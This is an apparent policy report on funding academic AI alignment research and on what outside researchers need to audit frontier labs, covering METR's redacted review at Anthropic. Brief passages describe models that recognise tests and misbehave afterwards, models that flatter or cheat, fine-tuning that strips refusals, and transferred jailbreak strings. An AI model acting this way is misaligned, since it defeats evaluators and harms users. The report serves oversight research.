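Conflicts of interest can also arise without companies, because in a small field the people best qualified to advise a fund will often want to apply to it. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, won one of the 60 grants. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board made the decisions, so Bengio may have had no part in them.

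### A second round that did not come

When the government announced the first grants, it said a second round would open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated this in *Our priority research areas*. AISI later replaced the promise with a notice in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants.

The Alignment Project was at least AISI's third grant scheme. The UK AI Security Institute reported choosing 20 projects from over 300 applications in an earlier programme on the wider risks of AI in society, and its *AISI Challenge Fund* had offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI may well keep spending similar amounts on universities, but each scheme has had its own rules and subjects, so a professor cannot plan to renew a grant the way a German cluster can plan to compete again. Anyone who prepared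 a proposal for the second round in spring 2026 had nowhere to submit it.

### What two years of funding buys

One Alignment Project grant went to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, group leaders at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute. They will study test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a safety evaluation and then misbehave with real users. The team plans to develop ways to measure and reduce test awareness, and will publish its data, code and methods, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

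The grant pays five researchers to work on this full time for two years. Another institution already employed the group leaders. Two of them, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, had joined the institute in the autumn of 2025, at about the time the applications were due. The British money therefore added a team to posts that German institutions had created. Without those posts, nobody could have applied, which is an argument for funding both professors and projects.

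The institute announced the grant in February 2026, so the money will probably run out in early 2028. Two years is too short for most doctorates, and team members who want to stay will have to start looking for another salary during the second year. The software and datasets will stay public, but a test for test awareness goes out of date as models improve, and nobody has promised to pay for updating it. The group also depends on a foreign government. If British ministers cut AISI's budget, people in Tübingen would lose their jobs, and German ministers would have no say.

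### How Canada's chairholders moved into safety

Canada announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 and gave CIFAR C$27 million to run a research programme alongside it (Brooks 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Ten of these were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 each, and each grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists them. The other two were networks with C$700,000 each over two years, one on AI in the legal system and one on inequality between languages, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (2025).

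CIFAR then promised about C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Another C$1 million or so went to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). By March 2026 the programme had therefore committed about C$4.4 million, or a sixth of its money. That is slow, but it means CIFAR can still give second and third grants to groups that do well, which the AI chairs programme could not do when its budget ran out.

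All ten of the first Catalyst projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. So did three of the four alignment projects, by CIFAR's count (Amii (2026) counts four), and two of the eight in the social sciences. Some of these professors were applying their expertise to a new subject. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who builds automated chemistry laboratories, proposed a safety system for them that includes something like an aircraft's black box.

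Bei Jiang, a chairholder in Edmonton, proposed using statistics to estimate the rate of language model failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Such estimates matter for checking companies' claims, because a model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail about 300 times a day. A statistician can work on this problem without having trained a frontier model.

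These cases show that a general AI chair leaves a professor free to take up safety, but they are weaker evidence that the chairs caused the move. CIFAR runs both the chairs and the safety grants, and it built the safety programme around the three national institutes to which every chairholder belongs, so chairholders were likely to win many of the grants anyway. Far fewer chairholders were on the social science projects, which drew on other departments. The safety grants may also have done more than the chairs to move these professors into safety research. Researchers could now test this, because the first Catalyst Grants should have ended around the middle of 2026. If the chairholders keep publishing on safety without the extra money, their chairs are probably helping.

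The programme also defines safety broadly. Several projects deal with disinformation, privacy or bias, which are worthwhile but mostly outside alignment. One of the projects closest to outside checking of AI models was the Vector Institute's study of the accuracy and reliability of 11 leading models.

### Larger sums outside the universities

The public grants look small beside what other organisations received in 2026:

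| Who pays | Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project funders | 60 projects at universities, non-profits and companies | £27 million |
| Canada, through CIFAR | Mainly university researchers | C$27 million |
| Canada and Germany | LawZero | C$150 million and €100 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Nvidia | British safety researchers | Compute worth $250 million |
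| Anthropic | Canadian universities, AI institutes and others | $10 million in credits |

LawZero aims to build a new kind of AI model that is safe by design. In September, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reported Canadian and German funding that shows governments will spend heavily on alignment. Canada's part alone is more than five times what it gave CIFAR for safety research, and would have paid for about 260 five-year AI chairs at the average award of May 2026. As with a German cluster, pooling the money pays for engineers and compute that separate professors could not afford, but it also makes the work depend on one organisation's leaders choosing the right approach.

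Resolution, whose founder came from AISI, works on alignment theory and careful experiments, and aims to automate part of the research. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

The grant also suggests that philanthropic funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. This one grant is 13 times that total, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

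Resolution is partly a competitor to universities, because it pays well above academic salaries and can hire the postdoctoral researchers a chairholder would want, as well as some professors. It also has a small budget for funding other groups, which could include some at universities. Its own income is not very secure either, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. Resolution expects more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation, and more after Anthropic's stock market listing. Both sources would grow with the success of companies that alignment researchers may have to criticise.

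Nvidia's offer is the most clearly useful to professors. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that the company will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies. The beneficiaries include Imperial College London and the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Imperial, Oxford and University College London (UCL) founded. One year of this computing is worth more than the whole Alignment Project by Nvidia's valuation, and the offer lasts longer than any of the project grants.

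However, Nvidia's gift consists of computing capacity, with no grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), so it cannot pay the researchers and engineers who would use the machines. Their salaries have to come from elsewhere, such as the £60 million that AI labs at Oxford and UCL received in June (Saran, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, 2026). Nvidia does not compete directly with the frontier labs, but it sells chips to most of them, so it has some interest in how the public sees their products.

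Frontier labs also offer support. Anthropic's $10 million for Canadian institutions comes as credits for using its Claude models (Nichols, *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, 2026). OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, access to its models and technical support, but it lasts only from September 2026 to February 2027 (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026). That is enough time to finish a paper but not to build a research group.

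### How much of the field is at universities?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of alignment researchers at universities. Such a count would be hard to make, because some researchers, like the statistician Jiang, spend only part of their time on alignment, and a doctoral student may change subject after one paper.

Of the new money described above, LawZero and Resolution have together been promised nearly $400 million, converted to US dollars, while the Alignment Project and CIFAR's programme come to about $55 million. Even if universities received all of the smaller sum, they would get about one dollar in eight of the combined total, and some of that sum has gone to non-profits, including LawZero.

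This leaves out professors' salaries, ordinary research grants, Nvidia's compute and the frontier labs' spending on their own alignment teams, which is probably the largest amount. Universities probably have a larger share of the researchers than of the money, because doctoral students cost much less than researchers at Resolution or a lab. Many of the university researchers are early in their careers and will soon have to decide where to work next.

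### Professors who went to labs

There is no count of alignment professors who have moved to frontier labs, but several well-known ones have gone on leave instead of resigning. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and then returned. The AI chairholder David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour, then went back to Toronto. Boaz Barak of Harvard joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on alignment and taught a course on AI safety at Harvard the following year. Sam Bowman went on leave from New York University to Anthropic in 2022 and was still leading alignment research there several years later.

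These cases cannot show how many professors return, because they involve prominent people and professors who left quietly are harder to find. They suggest that tenure helps, because a professor on leave has a job to come back to. Those who return, like the former heads of Google DeepMind's Edmonton office, may know labs well but still own shares or be bound to secrecy.

People also leave for other universities and for government. Gillian Hadfield, an AI chairholder, won one of the first Catalyst Grants for a project on alignment. By June 2025 she was on leave from Toronto and had a post at Johns Hopkins in the United States. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

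A postdoctoral researcher whose salary ends in 2028 can apply for another grant or accept an offer from a lab that pays several times as much. Researchers on short grants who leave have no post held for them, so they will have to compete for a university job if they want to return.

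## What does an academic need in order to check a frontier lab?

A professor with a chair can test a company's public products, study open-weight models and publish the results. Checking a frontier lab's claims about its strongest models also requires access that only the company or the law can grant, and someone who has to act on the findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did the most thorough outside check described here, spending eleven weeks working at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic then removed most of the important evidence from the published report.

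### From a claim to a consequence

To check a lab, a researcher has to choose one of its claims, obtain the model or the evidence behind the claim, run a test, publish the result without giving the lab a veto, and get the result to someone who must act on it.

| Step | What a professor already has | What a chair adds | What only a lab or a law can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | Expertise and freedom to pick a subject | Time away from teaching | A claim precise enough to test |
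| Obtain the model or evidence | Public products and open-weight models | Money for usage fees | Unreleased models, training data and internal test results |
| Run the test | Students, methods and a few processors | Wages for two or three people | Enough time with the model before its release |
| Publish | Tenure and academic journals | Income that the lab does not control | A promise not to block the paper, close accounts or sue |
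| Reach someone who must act | A reputation and some press contacts | A little more standing | A regulator or auditor with power over the lab |

An academic's check can fail at different steps, depending on the claim. If a company announces that its chatbot rarely flatters users, a professor can start testing the public product the same day, but the company can dispute any result because it never defined "rarely" or "flatters". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That claim is precise enough to test, but testing it requires access to the company's internal data.

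### What each level of access allows

A tester's conclusions depend heavily on how much of the system the company opens up. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester can use | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface ("black box") | The model's answers to the tester's questions | That the model can fail in the ways the tester found |
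| Deeper interface ("grey box") | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and sometimes further training | How often a failure happens, with fewer questions, and sometimes whether refusals hide a dangerous ability |
| Full weights ("white box") | All the model's parameters and the calculations inside it | What a much stronger search for failures finds, and some evidence of why the model behaves as it does |
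| Training data and internal records ("outside the box") | Datasets, code, documents and the company's own test results | Whether a training decision caused a problem, and whether the company reported its tests fairly |

Access to a model's weights does not include its training data or the company's internal records, so a tester with every parameter could still know nothing about how the company trained the model. Even full access to the records would not necessarily let a tester use the model.

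The main weakness of the public interface is that a tester can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so finding no failures proves little. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a language model that adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Through the public interface, a tester can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With the weights, the tester can train a program to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than many answers that show no pandering, though not proof, because a better program might have found the difference.

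An academic needs to be able to train a model further because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Developers train models to refuse, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of this. Testing what thieves could do with a stolen model therefore requires retraining the model, which the public interface normally does not allow.

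The public interface has advantages, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to it should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it shows how the system would behave in practice. Companies add filters and other safeguards that someone with only the weights can't test. The interface is therefore better for checking claims about the product, while the weights are better for checking what the model could do without its safeguards.

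Companies reasonably worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. They could let researchers run analyses remotely without copying the parameters, or have them work in secure rooms on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors who work this way. Casper and colleagues thought a company's own employees might be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals try to hire them. That argument is weaker for a professor whose students regularly take jobs at rival labs.

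Time is another limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests of a model. Yet *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A week's access would be even less useful to a professor in the middle of term. A chair's release from teaching would help, but an organisation with full-time staff would still find it easier to put other work aside.

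Outsiders' access also depends on the developer's discretion and often goes no further than the public interface, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *After the Award* (2026) lists several Anthropic and OpenAI programmes that help academics use the companies' products. These programmes make it easier to put questions to a model, which is useful but not the same as seeing inside it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

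METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. If a lab's models help build their successors, the lab could move too fast for outsiders to keep up.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

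The evaluators saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. They had a great deal of outside-the-box access, which suited a question about the company's progress rather than the behaviour of any one model.

METR concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Not everyone on the team agreed with the main conclusion.

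Readers can't check most of the findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back. METR was allowed to describe the missing material in general terms and to point out where its findings depended on it.

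Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since an evaluator of AI risk would want to avoid speeding up rival labs. But the same reason would justify removing almost any evidence about how a lab makes progress, and the public can only trust METR's judgement. Anthropic set narrower terms for the "employee-like" access it announced in October. Syzov (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, that it can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and that METR may publicly criticise those redactions. One of the categories is information about the design of Anthropic's models, which could still cover a lot.

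Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But when outsiders work by invitation, the lab can withdraw a question as easily as it can withhold evidence.

The access did reveal something that no outsider could have found alone. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version put it only just below two and added that it could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It agreed that the July models posed a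 low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on those it had, so the filing does not show that METR had changed the company's assessment.

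### Could a professor have done it?

Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. A well-funded chair could pay for that, so labour was not the main obstacle. METR took part because Anthropic invited it, after several earlier reviews in which the two had learned to work together. None of the organisations named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is a university. Besides METR, it lists the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and reports early talks with the AI company Hugging Face.

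Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Some professors would meet these criteria. A tenured professor with no industry ties would easily meet the second, but it is unclear whether many of the best-known AI professors would, because nobody publishes which of them own shares.

METR's independence is disputed. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The staffing objection is less convincing for a narrow question like this one, but the other two are fair. METR has acknowledged the social ties, and it disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of METR's evaluators a job during the assessment. The evaluator declined, and a colleague without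 that conflict reviewed the work.

Still, access has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risk from automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly worded staff survey. But METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

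A tenured professor who quarrelled with a lab would keep their salary but lose access as quickly as anyone else, so it helps to work with more than one lab. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for an earlier report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no control over the text. When several labs take part, a refusal by one is also easier to notice.

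### What open-weight models can and can't replace

Professors who can't get inside a lab can study the open-weight models that other companies release. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

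Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap between January and May 2026 at four months. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that labs use internally before releasing them.

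Even a gap of eight months would not matter for a lot of alignment research. With an open-weight model, a professor can:

- train several copies with different rewards and see which of them start to flatter users or cheat on tasks
- look for internal signals that distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones
- measure how much further training it takes to remove a model's refusals
- develop ways to detect when a model recognises a test, as the group in Tübingen plans to do.

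These questions are about how AI models in general go wrong and how to prevent it. A method that works on several open-weight models may well work on a closed one, but the professor would need a lab's help to find out.

Open-weight models are much less useful for checking a particular lab's claims. Academics can't use them to find out whether the lab's newest model cheats less than the last one, whether its filters stop requests for help with weapons, or whether the lab catches its own AI agents breaking rules inside the company. Developers usually keep their training data private even when they publish the weights, so it can be hard to trace a fault to its cause. And if some kinds of misbehaviour appear only in models more capable than any open one, academics who rely on open models won't be able to study them until those models catch up.

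### Compute

An academic who is allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while four large data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each provide 320.

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic AI researchers, found that a typical academic has about four processors. Respondents could typically use them for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computers, as Allen and Taufer (2026) noted in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. The survey spread through Twitter, university Slack channels and word of mouth, so it may not be representative. It also dates from April 2024, so professors may have more processors now, though the models have grown too.

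In 2024, Australian universities had on average 355 such processors for every 1,000 active users of their research computers, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, which studies the inner workings of AI models, reported roughly one 48-gigabyte processor per researcher, plus a few larger machines shared with the rest of the university (*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024).

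Much good research needs no more than this. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest link between the number of processors an institution had and how often its papers were cited. The link was stronger for total computing speed, but some institutions with little compute still produced highly cited work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from papers at leading conferences on language processing. But papers are cited for good ideas, which researchers can often test on a small model. Checking a large model requires running that model many thousands of times.

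A professor needs almost no processors to test a closed model through its public interface, because the company runs the model and charges for each answer. The cost is higher when the test is a long task for an AI agent rather than a single question. The professor also can't be sure the company will keep the same version available long enough for someone else to repeat the test.

Public computing schemes fill part of the gap. In the United States, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded US$35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. An older scheme, ACCESS, shares out time on national supercomputers, but its current funding ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer report that about 71 per cent of the users of these national systems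 between 2014 and 2023 came from the country's most research-intensive universities. An alignment professor at a smaller university could apply, but might have nobody to help with the application.

None of the schemes guarantees a professor a steady amount of compute for the full term of a chair. Canada's dedicated machines for AI researchers arrived years late, and companies can stop donating compute whenever they wish. Ordinary grants could pay for rented machines, but they have become harder to win. The National Science Foundation's success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

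### Engineers

Someone also has to keep the machines and the tests running. A test of an AI agent may involve a simulated company network, software that records everything the agent does, and barriers that stop it from reaching the real internet. Any of these can break when the lab changes its model or interface. A doctoral student can build such a system for a paper but has little reason to maintain it for five years.

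University pay scales make it hard to hire engineers. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports complaints from university staff that companies often poached their skilled IT workers, leaving some departments reliant on one person. Those complaints came from discussions about teaching AI, but research groups recruit from the same pool. A state-funded chair does not solve this, because a university normally pays engineers on its own scale, whoever provides the money.

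AI coding agents may now do part of the engineers' work. METR has already used Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. Using a lab's own models seems fine for routine programming, since the researcher can check the code. It is riskier when the agent has to judge whether a model from the same company misbehaved, so a careful professor would use a rival's model or an open-weight one for those judgements.

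### Account bans and lawsuits

Even a researcher who uses only the public product in effect needs the company's permission, because the company can close the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service ruled out independent testing of most sensitive flaws. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to, and the company sees the same request it would see in a real attempt. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits.

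Longpre and colleagues drew on their own experience and informal talks with other researchers, so they could not show how common these problems were. But the effects they described are plausible. Researchers chose less sensitive subjects, delayed publishing, or shared their findings only with people they knew. Company access programmes did not solve the problem, because researchers with friends at the company seemed to get in more easily. A professor with a chair is in the same position as other researchers, and may have more to lose, since a ban could also interrupt the group's other work.

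Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A "legal safe harbor" is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A "technical safe harbor" protects their accounts, for example by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to authorise. That arrangement would give companies less say over who gets access, but the universities would have to answer for any researcher who misused it.

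People who look for security holes in ordinary software have more legal protection than people who test AI models. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. A lawyer for HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding software flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy does not clearly cover all AI research. A model's tendency to flatter its users, for example, is not a security hole. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

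CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a voluntary scheme that HackerOne launched in 2026. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against authorised researchers, and to support them if others do. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and decides what they work on. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to notify the company and agree on the timing first. This is normal for security holes, where early publication helps attackers. It would be a poor rule for a finding that a company's safety claim is false, because the company could use the delay to prepare its response.

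### Findings that labs acted on

Academics have sometimes made companies change their products. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators used open-weight models to generate strings of odd characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models such as GPT-4, whose internals they could not see. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the published strings but not the general method. Casper and colleagues cite this kind of transferred attack as among the most effective against the leading models of the time.

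The case shows that a university group can find a real fault in a frontier model without special access. It also shows how hard it is for academics to stay independent of the labs. One of the professors, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board the following year. He probably has more influence over the company's safety decisions than he had as a critic, but he can no longer be an independent check on it.

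In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other universities used the word probabilities that public interfaces revealed to work out hidden details of closed models, including the size of one of their layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The changes fixed the leak but left outside testers with less information. Charnock and colleagues list word probabilities among the tools that make a tester's estimates more accurate.

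In both cases the company could fix the fault quickly and had its own reasons to do so. Getting a lab to delay a release or correct a safety claim is much harder, and a professor usually cannot force it to do either.

### Laws that could make a lab listen

Several new laws give someone that power, although none is mainly about professors. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the rules in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains the Illinois law.

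| Law | Starts | What it requires of large developers | What a professor could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Written commitments to compare with the lab's conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The same |
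| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Possible work for an auditor |
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2024 | Access for the European Commission when it investigates a model | A place on the scientific panel |

The American laws help academics most in choosing a claim to check, because companies must publish definite statements about how they test their models and what results would make them hold back a release. A false statement could also interest a state attorney general, which a misleading blog post might not. But the published frameworks do not give outsiders any right to see the models.

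Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI labs. These audits could have more effect than academic papers because labs can't refuse them. The law will matter to professors only if auditors need them. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, and if AI labs do the same, they may prefer large firms that know how to keep clients. Auditors will still need tests and people who can run them. Universities could supply both, much as they train accountants but don't audit companies.

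The EU offers professors a more direct route through the AI Act, which sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of any AI provider. The panel can alert the European Commission when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model, and it may appoint panel members to do the testing. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and it can fine companies that refuse.

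On paper, a professor on the panel could therefore obtain the model, test it and reach a regulator with the power to act, without the lab's invitation. But the professor would work at the Commission's request and under its secrecy rules, so publishing the evidence could be as difficult as it was for METR. The Commission would also decide which models to investigate, and it may be reluctant to use its strongest powers against an American company when trade relations are tense.

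## How would a chair programme for alignment have to be designed, and when would another instrument do better?

A chair on today's usual terms cannot pay for checks on a frontier lab. A small testing team with rented compute would cost about C$1.2 million a year, while a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair leaves about C$42,000 for research. A government could design a better chair, and existing programmes suggest which terms it would need. But a professor who starts work two or three years after the call will be too late to assess a model that a company plans to release next month. A government institute or a non-profit evaluator can assess it sooner, and both already have better access.

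### What a year of each award buys

The awards differ in length and currency, so the table shows each in Canadian dollars per year, at rates of about C$1.85 to the pound and C$1.37 to the US dollar.

| Award | Sum and period | Per year | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Research Chair, Tier 1 | C$200,000 a year for 7 years | C$200,000 | About C$42,000 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair | About C$570,000 over 5 years | C$114,000 | About C$48,000, for students |
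| Canada Excellence Research Chair, early competitions | C$10 million over 7 years | C$1.4 million, plus the same in matching funds | Most of it |
| Canada Excellence Research Chair, now | C$8 million over 8 years | C$1 million | C$600,000 to C$800,000 |
| Alignment Project grant | About £450,000 over 2 years | C$415,000 | Most of it |

The periods for two of these are uncertain. Davidson gives no period for the C$24 million that CIFAR divided among 42 chairs. Five years is the usual term, but if the money covered only three years, each chair would get about C$190,000 a year.

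Alignment Project grants had no standard length. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* required applicants to keep their costs in proportion to a project of four to six months, but Tel Aviv University's notice of the call gave no fixed limit. The table uses two years, the length of the Tübingen grant. If the average Alignment Project grant lasted six months, it would be worth C$1.7 million a year, four times the figure in the table. The Canadian projects get up to C$165,000 a year, as Brooks reported.

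Universities may claim overheads of up to 25 per cent of the direct costs of research from the current Excellence Chairs, according to the Government of Canada's *2022 Canada Excellence Research Chairs Competition* (2022). If a university claims the maximum and pays the professor from its own budget, C$800,000 of the C$1 million remains. If it instead charges the award C$250,000 for the professor's salary and benefits, about C$600,000 remains.

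Suppose a testing team has three engineers and two doctoral students. Each engineer costs C$200,000 a year with benefits. Britain is giving its new AI labs at Oxford and University College London (UCL) £2 million each to hire at least ten doctoral students, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That is at most £200,000 a student, or about C$92,000 a year over a four-year doctorate. To run the largest open-weight models, the team would need perhaps 16 data-centre processors. Renting them for half the year at US$3 an hour each would cost about C$290,000, and queries to closed models would cost another C$100,000.

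The total is a little under C$1.2 million a year. The wages, rental price and usage fees are round assumptions, so the total could easily be a third too high or too low. Doubling the engineers' pay, to come closer to what companies offer, would raise it to about C$1.8 million. If AI coding agents did the work of two of the three engineers, it would fall to about C$800,000, though the agents' fees would offset some of the saving.

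Paying for one such team would take the research money from 28 Tier 1 chairs or the full funding of about ten AI chairs. A current Excellence Chair covers half to two-thirds of the cost. Only the early Excellence Chairs, with their matching funds, covered it comfortably.

Of today's Canadian schemes, the new Goldenberg chairs come closest. The larger ones pay C$1 million a year, and the university can ask for another C$100,000 a year for six years to recruit a junior researcher from abroad. Universities can also apply for up to C$6 million for equipment and its running costs, according to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat. The equipment fund holds C$400 million for up to 100 chairs, so with 100 chairs the average cannot exceed C$4 million, or C$500,000 a year over eight years. That would still cover the team's compute, so a Goldenberg chair in alignment, if there were one,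 could pay for the whole team.

### From the call to the first result

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

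Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. The next table compares that pace with the time each kind of award needs to produce a first result. The assumed time is 18 months from the start date for a professor who has to move and hire people, and 12 months for an existing group.

| Award | Call to start | Call to first result | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
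| Excellence Chair, early competitions | About 36 months | 54 months | About 33,000 times |
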